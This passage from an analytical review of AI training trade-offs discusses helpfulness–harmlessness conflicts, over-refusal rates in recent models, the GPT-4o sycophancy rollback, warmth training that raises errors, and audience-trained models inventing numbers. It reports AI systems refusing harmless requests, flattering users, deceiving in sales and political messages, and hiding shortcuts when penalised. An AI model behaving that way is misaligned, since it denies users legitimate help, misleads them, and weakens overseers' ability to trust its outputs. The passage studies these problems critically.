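Doing this to the harmlessness models lowered their accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. The same change to the helpfulness models lowered their accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that neurons serving one objective often suppress the other.

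Damage that made the models' choices more random could produce much the same pattern. Random scoring gives 50% accuracy on tasks with two replies to choose from, so added randomness would lower the accuracy of a model that starts at 90% and raise that of one that starts at 10%. Across the 17 two-reply tasks in the benchmark RewardBench, switching off the neurons moved the two specialists' accuracy closer to 50% in 33 of 34 cases. The harmlessness models, for example, fell from 98.7% to 71.2% on harmful XSTest prompts and rose from 5.8% to 32.8% on harmless ones. The selected neurons do matter, since switching off random ones had less effect, but the gains on the opposite objective are weak evidence of suppression.

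Another experiment gives better evidence of conflict. About half of the important neurons were the same in the two specialists, compared with 30% for random selections from the same layers. Switching off these shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons important to only one objective lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

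Tanwar and Atanasova then copied the shared neurons' activations from each specialist into the mixed models. They scored each pair of copies +1 if both changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. The average was −0.50 on harmlessness tasks, compared with +0.38 for random neurons, so the two specialists seem to use the shared neurons in incompatible ways on those tasks. On helpfulness tasks, the average was only −0.04.

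#### Reward model or assistant

Tanwar and Atanasova did not train any assistants, so their results don't show how much the reward models' mistakes would affect users. In principle, the damage could be serious. If a reward model scores refusals above good answers to harmless questions, an assistant that learns from it perfectly will refuse those questions.

An assistant can also become evasive even when the reward model is sound. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the mix of prompts, the lack of good replies to imitate, and the fact that refusing is easy to learn. Adding more helpfulness prompts can reduce this kind of evasiveness, but it won't correct a reward model that ranks replies wrongly. Testing the reward model on pairs of refusals and answers would help developers tell which problem they have.

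Separate reward models keep the two objectives from competing for the same neurons in the scorer, but the assistant still has to learn both with one set of parameters. Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *When the Model Said ‘No Comment’, We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead*, describe interference between objectives at that stage too. They fine-tune for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty separately, then combine the results, and report gains on all three.

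### Harmlessness first, then helpfulness

Developers who don't want helpfulness to compensate for harm can rank the two objectives instead of weighting them. Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026) call this priority alignment in *SPA*. A reply's helpfulness counts only if the reply is harmless enough. This is a form of conditioned reward, like the one that rewarded brevity only in correct maths answers.

Their training method uses a stricter rule, under which the more harmless of two replies wins and helpfulness only breaks ties. Suppose one reply scores 10 for harmlessness and 2 for helpfulness, and another scores 9 for both. The first reply wins under this rule. The second would win under an equally weighted sum, or under a rule that treated any harmlessness score of 9 or more as good enough.

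A weighted sum can rank every pair of replies as the strict rule does. If both scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10, two replies can differ by at most nine points in helpfulness. A one-point lead in harmlessness therefore outweighs any deficit in helpfulness if harmlessness has more than nine times the weight.

SPA needs no human ratings. The model writes several replies to a prompt, scores each for harmlessness and helpfulness, and uses them to write an improved reply. The method keeps the improved reply only if it scores above all the others on both objectives. It also drops prompts whose scores vary too much or not at all. Finally, it forms pairs of better and worse replies and trains the model on them, giving more weight to pairs with a larger gap in scores.

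Huang and colleagues compared SPA with Reward Soups, which trains a model for each objective and blends them in a chosen ratio, and with Self-Criticism, in which a model evaluates and improves its own replies. These are GPT-4o's average scores for versions of Llama 3.1 8B on a set of safety prompts:

| Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.62 | 5.23 |
| Reward Soups, 6:4 in favour of harmlessness | 9.87 | 6.14 |
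| Reward Soups, 7:3 | 9.80 | 5.94 |
| Reward Soups, 8:2 | 9.30 | 6.85 |
| Reward Soups, 9:1 | 9.90 | 6.17 |
| Self-Criticism | 9.65 | 7.68 |
| SPA | 9.90 | 7.14 |

SPA matched or beat every blend on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Self-Criticism was more helpful than SPA but less harmless. Huang and colleagues rank SPA first overall, using averages that count harmlessness 5, 10 or 20 times as much as helpfulness. Self-Criticism would rank first if harmlessness counted less than about 2.2 times as much as helpfulness.

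The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of putting harmlessness first, because SPA also trains on improved replies. An improved reply is better than the other reply in its pair on both objectives, so any weighted sum would also choose it. The priority rule changes the outcome only for pairs of original replies. The blends are also an unreliable baseline, since moving from 7:3 to 8:2 lowered harmlessness when it should have raised it.

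Results on unseen prompts were mixed. On JailbreakTrigger, SPA raised harmlessness from 9.07 to 9.80 and helpfulness from 4.99 to 6.35. On WildGuard, it raised harmlessness from 8.22 to 9.29 but lowered helpfulness from 6.11 to 5.26. A version of SPA that kept the priority rule but trained with DPO avoided this loss, scoring 9.57 for harmlessness and 6.25 for helpfulness on WildGuard, both higher than the original model's scores.

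### Needless refusals in current models

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported that the model replied harmlessly to 99.78% of harmful requests and refused 0.23% of harmless ones. The earlier Sonnet 4.5 had refused only 0.05% of the harmless requests.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in Anthropic's coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. In July, the company reported that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless replies and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

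Some systems also have classifiers, separate programs that can block a request even if the assistant would have answered it. In June Anthropic reported that the model behind Claude Fable 5 very rarely refused acceptable requests related to its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. But the released product had strict classifiers that could pass a request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that a writer triggered them by asking "What is protein?", although the same question later got a normal answer.

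Outside testers saw the effect on ordinary benchmarks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. Another testing firm, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI published one set of scores that included Opus 4.8's answers, which reflects the help a user eventually gets, and another that counted every refusal as a failure, which reflects what Fable 5 itself provides.

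By September, Anthropic had reduced false alarms for Fable 5.1 to below Fable 5's level at launch. Its classifiers were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's, and Anthropic said they would continue to block some harmless requests because of the model's greater hacking ability.

In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cybersecurity help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover only harmful requests. Judging how the change affected legitimate security researchers would also require both models' refusal rates on harmless cybersecurity requests.

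## Chat assistants: pleasing people and telling the truth

A chatbot can mislead people even when no one intends harm. If users rate replies higher for agreeing with them, training on those ratings can make the chatbot sycophantic, and its high ratings will make the training look successful. OpenAI believes something like this happened to ChatGPT in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released a new version of its model GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

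In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' clicks on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It had also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

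A new reward can weaken an old one even if nobody changes the old one's weight. Suppose the main reward gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering reply 0.6, while a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gives them 0.4 and 0.9. The main reward alone favours the candid reply. If the ratings count half as much as the main reward, the candid reply totals 1.0 and the flattering one 1.05, so training favours flattery. The flattering reply scores higher whenever the ratings count more than 0.4 times as much as the main reward.

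OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures. It also didn't describe any training runs that left out one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the problem came from the thumbs data.

The new version did well on automated tests of maths, coding and chat, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, while the small share of users who got it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users than to the experts and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

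The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. It tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used ChatGPT. If users' ratings favour flattery, a model that flatters will do well on a test based on those ratings. The video experiments had a similar weakness, because the judge that supplied the reward very probably graded the results too.

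Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version of the model, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

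### Do people prefer agreement?

OpenAI's explanation assumes that users tend to reward agreement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

Two of the experiments used disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In each dispute, the forum's users had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. Participants imagined being that person and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not.

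Participants rated the agreeing replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. They also rated their likelihood of coming back with similar questions 13% higher. In the live conversations, the gap in quality ratings was about half a point on a seven-point scale.

Participants who had talked to the agreeing chatbot also rated themselves 25% more in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends than those who had talked to the critical one. Both effects were larger in the imagined disputes.

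If people also return more often to a chatbot that agrees with them, a developer who replaces thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with a measure of continued use may still reward agreement. Long-term satisfaction could be a better measure, since people may come to regret following bad advice, but these experiments ended after one conversation and so couldn't test this.

In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues also made some replies warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. This difference in tone had no significant effect on the quality ratings or on how right participants felt. Participants seem to have liked being told they were right, whether or not the reply was friendly.

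The experiments compared agreement only with disapproval. The team had tried neutral replies, but participants often read them as agreement. A tactful reply that explained the other person's view might please users as much as flattery does. In the live conversations, some participants may have been right, so agreeing with them may not always have been a mistake. The team also didn't train a model on the ratings, so what training would produce is only inferred from what people prefer.

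Sycophancy is common in models already on the market. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 2,000 disputes in which the forum had condemned the person's behaviour. On average, the models endorsed that behaviour in 51% of cases.

### Training on warmer replies

OpenAI's update changed several things at once. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tried to change only the tone of a model's replies. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and asked GPT-4o to make the 3,667 replies warmer without changing their meaning or facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations, ranging in size from Llama 8B, with 8 billion parameters, to GPT-4o itself.

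The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. The models learned to imitate warm replies, and training did not reward their own answers for warmth or accuracy. The results may therefore differ from what happens when developers reward warmth.

The team tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and disinformation, with GPT-4o marking the answers. The original models were wrong on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the task. Warm training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average rise was 7.43 points. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for plain questions.)

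In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's 2026 summary of the study (which has the same title), a warm model asked whether coughing can prevent a heart attack might answer that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

The team also asked the same questions with an added sentence about the user's feelings, a false belief, or both. The next table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

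| What the user's message contained | Extra errors from warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and any emotion | 8.9 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Both versions of each model made more mistakes when users stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London," but the warm models got worse by more. In the same analysis, the warm models' error rate was already 6.8 points higher when the user expressed no belief or emotion, so only about 4 points of the 11-point gap reflect a greater tendency to give way to the user.

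The gap in reliability between the warm models and the originals widened when users expressed sadness, and these users may have most needed a reliable answer. Happiness and anger had no significant effect on the gap.

#### Was warmth the cause?

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the training data contain, so the team ran several checks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. A developer who relied on these tests would have missed almost all of the loss of accuracy.

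The team also trained three of the models on cold versions of the same replies, which were direct, concise and unemotional. The change in error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, depending on the model and the type of question. Fine-tuning on these conversations was therefore not enough to cause the loss of accuracy. Warm answers were also shorter, but this explained little of the loss, since adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

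A system prompt asking three of the original models to be warm also made them less accurate in some cases, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than with fine-tuning.

These checks leave open which part of warmth caused the harm. GPT-4o had instructions to make the rewrites friendly and informal, but also to reassure users and validate their feelings. A model trained on such replies may learn to validate people's beliefs as well. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, a warm reply could criticise the user and a neutral one could agree, so warmth and agreement can be separated in a single reply. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists.

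The rewrites could also have introduced factual errors. The team compared 50 of them with the originals, but if 2% of all the rewrites contained an error, a sample of 50 would have a 36% chance of including none of those. The cold rewrites make this explanation less likely, since GPT-4o produced them too, though softening a correction is more likely to change its meaning than shortening it.

Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every way of making a model warmer would have the same effect. Commercial developers may use more elaborate training, and users may rarely send messages that combine a factual question with strong feelings. On the other hand, companion apps may train on conversations far more emotional than those in the study, and the study's questions all had clear answers, unlike much of what people ask a companion.

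The study also doesn't report how many answers were both warm and correct. That share could have risen even though accuracy fell. For example, if 20% of a model's answers were warm and 80% were correct before training, and 90% were warm and 72% were correct afterwards, the share that were both would have risen from at most 20% to at least 62%. But under this joint pass rate, a cold, correct answer and a warm, wrong one count as equal failures. For a medical question, the wrong answer is far worse, so a developer would also need to set a minimum for accuracy.

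### Changing the users in the training data

Cheung and Yang (2026) argue in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* that warmth need not make a model less safe, and that the problem lies in the training conversations. In ordinary warm training data, the assistant is friendly and also does what the user wants, so a model may learn the two together. They propose including users who are harder to please.

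Cheung and Yang started with the same collection of ChatGPT conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues. They had GPT-4o rewrite the users' messages to sound sceptical and blunt, then rewrite the replies to stay warm and calm without giving way to pressure. For comparison, they also used the earlier method, which makes the replies warmer and leaves the users' messages unchanged.

The table measures safety rather than accuracy. It shows how often four small models failed to refuse, first on 300 direct requests for harmful help and then on 265 prompts that included various tricks.

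| Model | Direct: original (%) | Direct: warm (%) | Direct: warm, blunt users (%) | Tricks: original (%) | Tricks: warm (%) | Tricks: warm, blunt users (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 38.0 | 51.7 | 42.3 | 67.2 | 76.6 | 62.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.7 | 56.3 | 27.7 | 87.9 | 82.3 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 | 78.5 | 32.1 | 37.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.7 | 36.0 | 26.7 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 72.5 |

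Ordinary warm training didn't consistently make the models less safe. After it, two models refused direct requests less often and two refused them much more often. Ibrahim and colleagues had found almost no change in refusals.

There is better evidence that the data matter. Training with blunt users gave a lower failure rate than ordinary warm training in seven of the eight comparisons, and three of those differences pass the paper's strictest test of significance. In a separate experiment with mental-health conversations, training with blunt users did better in all eight comparisons. Cheung and Yang overstate the results when they write that the method improved both measures on all four models, because SmolLM3 and Qwen failed slightly more often on direct requests than their original versions did.

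The scoring is also crude, because a program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry". In one published example, a user asks how to torture someone, and the model apologises and claims not to understand the question. That reply is safe but evasive, and the test can't distinguish it from a clear and tactful refusal. The program could also count a harmful answer as a refusal if it contained a sympathetic phrase.

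A trade-off with warmth also remained. When Cheung and Yang made the users blunt but left the assistant's replies unchanged, three of the four models had their lowest failure rates on direct requests, but Qwen and Mistral became less warm than before training. When they also rewrote the replies, all four models became warmer than before training. But Llama and Mistral were still less warm than after ordinary warm training, and MMLU scores fell by 1.5 to 3.9 points.

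The study doesn't test misconceptions or false beliefs, so it can't show whether blunt users in the training data would prevent the errors that Ibrahim and colleagues found. It does give some reason to think that a side effect of warm training depends on what else the model learns from the examples.

### Training on what an audience chooses

Unlike the warmth study, El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) had an audience select the training examples. El and Zou asked two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material.

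For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 different people, each of whom chose between the two. El and Zou trained the model to imitate the message that most of the simulated people preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what each simulated person thought of the two messages. Neither version included a reward for honesty.

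El and Zou then compared the trained models with the originals on 1,024 new cases per task. GPT-4o checked all the messages for several problems. It counted a pitch as misrepresentation if the pitch looked like an unfair or deceptive sales practice. In the paper, "disinformation" covered only numbers that were not in the source. For instance, one post about a bombing in Quetta said 80 people had died when the article said at least 78.

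The table shows the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean the simulated audience liked the trained and original models equally.

| Task | Model | Win rate against the original (%) | Problem | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| | Llama | 55.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0 | Invented numbers | 5.7 | 7.2 |
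| | | | Populist language | 26.7 | 29.9 |
| | Llama | 54.9 | Invented numbers | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| | | | Populist language | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5 | Invented numbers | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| | | | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| | Llama | 52.4 | Invented numbers | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| | | | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Nine of the ten problems became more common, but the paper's best-known figures make the changes look larger than they were. According to the abstract, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. No real sales took place, and the 6.3% means that Llama won 56.3% of its contests. The 14% is the relative increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more deceptive pitches in 1,024.

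Those two figures also come from different versions of the training. Llama's 6.3-point gain came from imitation alone, which raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. The 14% rise came from text feedback, which produced a gain of 5.9 points.

For elections, the abstract combines results from different models. The 4.9-point gain in votes came from Llama. The increases of 22.3% in invented numbers and 12.5% in populist language came from Qwen, which gained only 2.4 points in that run. The social media figures all came from Qwen, which gained 7.5 points while invented numbers became 188.6% more common and encouragement of unsafe acts rose by 16.3%.

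#### Which increases are real?

The 14% rise in deceptive sales pitches could easily be noise. GPT-4o checked the messages three times. It found misrepresentation in 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% of Llama's pitches before training, and in 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54% after training on text feedback. Most of the increase comes from the single low reading before training.

The increase in invented numbers in Qwen's social media posts is much harder to dismiss. They appeared in about 17 of 1,024 posts before training and about 49 afterwards, a far larger difference than chance would normally produce.

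El and Zou repeated the experiments with a different simulated audience, whose members were described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist language rose again, by 19% on average, as did misrepresentation, by 18%. Invented numbers in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

The repeat also gives a rough idea of the noise, because the audience should make no difference to a model that hasn't yet been trained on the audience's choices. The original Llama invented numbers in 7.8% of its social media posts in one set of experiments and 5.9% in the other. Most of the increases in the table are smaller than that difference. But Qwen's rate after text feedback was 4.8% both times, well above either measurement of the original Qwen.

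#### Did the audience reward deception?

A model can win more comparisons and also invent more facts without one causing the other. For example, the judges may have liked detail, and a model that adds details will get some of them wrong.

If GPT-4o caught most of the problems, the rates in the table show that deception can't explain most of the gains. Llama's trained pitches won 55.9% of their contests, and GPT-4o flagged 2.6% of the pitches. Even if every flagged pitch had won, the others would still have won nearly 55% of their contests. By the same calculation, Qwen's posts without invented numbers won at least 55% of theirs.

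This suggests that a developer could reduce the problem by discarding any message that fails an honesty check, even if the audience preferred it. Doing so would apply the logic of a conditioned reward to the choice of training examples, and would remove only a few per cent of them. El and Zou suggest using such checks during training, but warn that no fixed set will catch every form of bad behaviour.

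#### How much a simulated audience can show

The simulated audience did predict one human preference. El and Zou showed people pairs of sales pitches, one from the original Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), very close to its simulated win rate. Those answers came from only 38 people and covered 49 products, so the result is less certain than it would be with 925 independent answers.

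That test covered sales only. As in the simulation, participants saw two pitches but not the product, so they couldn't tell if one pitch included an invented feature. Real customers can return a phone case that turns out not to be silicone, and voters can read a fact-check. El and Zou acknowledge that real audiences might penalise invented claims, which would reduce the incentive to make them.

The audience was also strange, with 20 personas drawn from a collection that includes film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. One language model simulated all of them, so their preferences may have been more alike than those of 20 real people. The trained models may also have partly learned to write in a style that GPT-4o-mini favors.

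### Rewarding honesty directly

In these experiments, honesty was missing from the training signal or had too little influence on it. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tried rewarding honesty in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026). They wrote realistic conversations that test whether a model under pressure shows a particular good trait, such as truthfulness, willingness to admit uncertainty, openness to correction or concern for people's welfare. In one type of scenario, the model has to acknowledge doubt about a scientific conclusion that it could easily overstate.

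They mixed a small amount of this material into ordinary reinforcement learning and compared the result with a model trained from the same starting point with the same amount of computing power, but without the material. The model trained on good traits did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, which covered topics including honesty, deception, sycophancy and health advice.

The gains also spread between subjects. When the researchers used only conversations about health, the model improved on tests of deception and other misconduct unrelated to health. When they left out health and science, it still improved on health. This would be surprising if the model had only memorised good answers for particular situations.

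The model was also harder to corrupt. Prompts to play a harmful character lowered its scores less than they lowered the comparison model's. Prompts for helpful behaviour worked about equally well on both, so the training hadn't simply made the model ignore instructions.

If the training had made no difference and the evaluations were independent, 44 or more improvements out of 53 would be extremely unlikely. But many of the evaluations probably overlap, since several measure deception or dishonesty, so the count exaggerates the strength of the evidence. It also gives tiny and large improvements equal weight. Jagadeesh and colleagues don't identify the other nine evaluations in their post, and any negative effect of the training would be most likely to appear there.

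The results show that training can improve several kinds of honesty and safety together. They are less informative about the conflict behind the GPT-4o update, because the post doesn't report whether users liked the more honest model as much. If Cheng and colleagues are right about what people prefer, a less sycophantic model could lose some thumbs-up ratings even if it gave better advice. To find out, OpenAI would have to give both models to users and count the replies that are accurate and well received.

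Penalising bad behaviour may only hide it. Google reported in October 2026 that penalising shortcuts that a model discussed openly had made them less visible. This did not show that the model took fewer shortcuts.

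## Preference training: better answers, worse calibration and less variety

Feedback training can also weaken abilities that the feedback doesn't measure. OpenAI documented this with InstructGPT, which it built from the pretrained model GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that people preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, but that preference training had lowered scores on several standard tests. They worried that this loss, known as an alignment tax, would give developers a reason to prefer models without the training.

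### What InstructGPT lost

The table shows scores out of 100 for the 175-billion-parameter models, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Then reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning plus pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with some unanswerable questions (SQuADv2) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| Reading, with counting and comparison (DROP) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
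| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The last column shows the results of OpenAI's remedy, which was to keep training the model to predict pretraining text during reinforcement learning. This reversed about 78% of the drop on SQuADv2 and 69% of the drop in translation, and people liked the answers about as much as before. It also doubled the training time.

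A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model did not work as well. When Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty to 100 times its usual size for a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the reward fell sharply and the reading scores still didn't fully recover.

Supervised fine-tuning, which came before preference training, accounted for 11.7 of the 14.5 points lost on DROP. Some of the loss may reflect the form of the answers. DROP's score measures word overlap with a short reference answer, so a chatty reply loses marks even if it is right. Putting four example passages in the prompt removed the fine-tuned model's loss (it scored 35.9, against 35.3 for GPT-3), but the model trained by reinforcement learning still scored only 27.8.

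### Calibration

Test scores like these may not show a change in a model's confidence. A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at other levels.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It has 90% confidence in 60 answers, of which 45 are right (75%), and 60% confidence in the other 40, of which 22 are right (55%). Its confidence is 15 points too high in the first group and 5 points too high in the second. The expected calibration error, or ECE, averages these gaps, weighted by the number of answers:

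ECE = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11

A model with a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) of zero isn't necessarily useful. For example, a model that gets 30% of questions right and always has 30% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are more likely to be right.

A model can express its confidence in words or through the probability it assigns to an answer. Pretraining tends to make these probabilities accurate. The penalty in pretraining is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the text that came next. If one of two continuations occurs 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.76 when the model gives it a probability of 90%, and 0.61 when the model gives it 70%. Training therefore pulls the probability towards 70%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a more general version of this result.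 It also reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

Suppose answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B is right the other 30%, and a model gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it picks A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, its average reward is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If it always picks A, its average reward is 0.7. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the probability of picking A towards 100%, although A is right only 70% of the time.

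Training a model to maximize reward also reduces variety. If a reward model scores one joke slightly above ten others, always telling that joke earns the highest reward. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model limits this effect but doesn't remove it.

### Confidence before and after training

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compares pretrained models with the chat versions their developers released. The table shows results on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with up to ten options per question.

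| Model | Accuracy, pretrained (%) | Accuracy, chat (%) | ECE, pretrained | ECE, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.2 | 14.2 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9 | 29.8 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4 | 39.8 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4 | 47.8 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7 | 28.1 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1 | 32.8 | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6 | 43.1 | 0.06 | 0.45 |

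Accuracy rose for three models and fell for four, never by more than 3 points. Calibration error rose at least fivefold for all seven, because confidence rose while accuracy changed little. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%, while the 12B model's accuracy fell from 34.7% to 33.6%.

The chat versions went through several kinds of training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the damage came from preferences. Training on preferences can also make a model too cautious. InstructGPT hedged too much, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was because OpenAI told its raters to reward humility. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately.

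Hu and colleagues measured variety with NoveltyBench, which counts the distinct ideas in a model's answers to open-ended requests. The chat version of Gemma-3-12B gave less varied answers than the pretrained version. But the chat version scored higher, 18.2 to 7.7, on SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the spread of answers in a group of people. Training that narrows a model's own answers can evidently still improve its predictions of how people differ.

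### Averaging the weights

Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Hu and colleagues blended each model's weights from before and after chat training:

new weight = (1 − λ) × weight before + λ × weight after

With λ = 0.5, a weight that went from 0.2 to 0.6 becomes 0.4. This needs no further training. (The main experiments followed a curved path between the two sets of weights, but straight-line averages gave similar results.)

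These are the results for Gemma-3-12B. IFEval measures how often a model follows explicit instructions, and a higher ToxiGen score means less toxic output.

| λ | MMLU-Pro (%) | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval (%) | Hard maths (%) | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 16.3 | 43.2 |
| 0.4 | 44.3 | 0.22 | 40.7 | 38.8 | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.35 | 55.5 | 48.5 | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 55.1 | 58.2 |
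| 1 (chat) | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 86.4 |

At λ = 0.4, the averaged model was more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either parent, and averaging had removed about 62% of the increase in calibration error. All seven averages from 0.1 to 0.7 beat both parents, so the improvement probably wasn't just luck from picking the best of nine. The chat model's loss of accuracy on this test was therefore avoidable, as was much of its overconfidence.

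That doesn't make the whole alignment tax avoidable. Hu and colleagues describe such averages as Pareto-superior, which is true of accuracy and calibration on MMLU-Pro. But the model with λ = 0.4 followed instructions far less often than the chat version, and its ToxiGen score was no better than the pretrained model's. Across all five columns, the chat version is still on the Pareto front.

An average with λ = 0.9 looks like a better compromise between ability and calibration. It stayed within a point of the chat version on instructions and maths, and it was more accurate and better calibrated on MMLU-Pro. But it lost about two-thirds of the improvement in ToxiGen, which a developer who checked only ability and calibration would miss.

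Hu and colleagues warn that averaged models need their own safety tests. They also state that no averaged model was less safe than the pretrained model, but all nine averaged Qwen2.5-7B models scored slightly lower on ToxiGen, with scores of 57.8 to 59.3 compared with 60.3 for the pretrained model.

The gains in accuracy were larger for bigger models and varied by test. On MMLU-Pro, the best averages of the 12B and 27B Gemma models beat the chat versions by more than 4 points, while the smaller models gained little. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, none of the nine averages of Gemma-3-12B in the main series beat the chat version.

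### Why tests reward guessing

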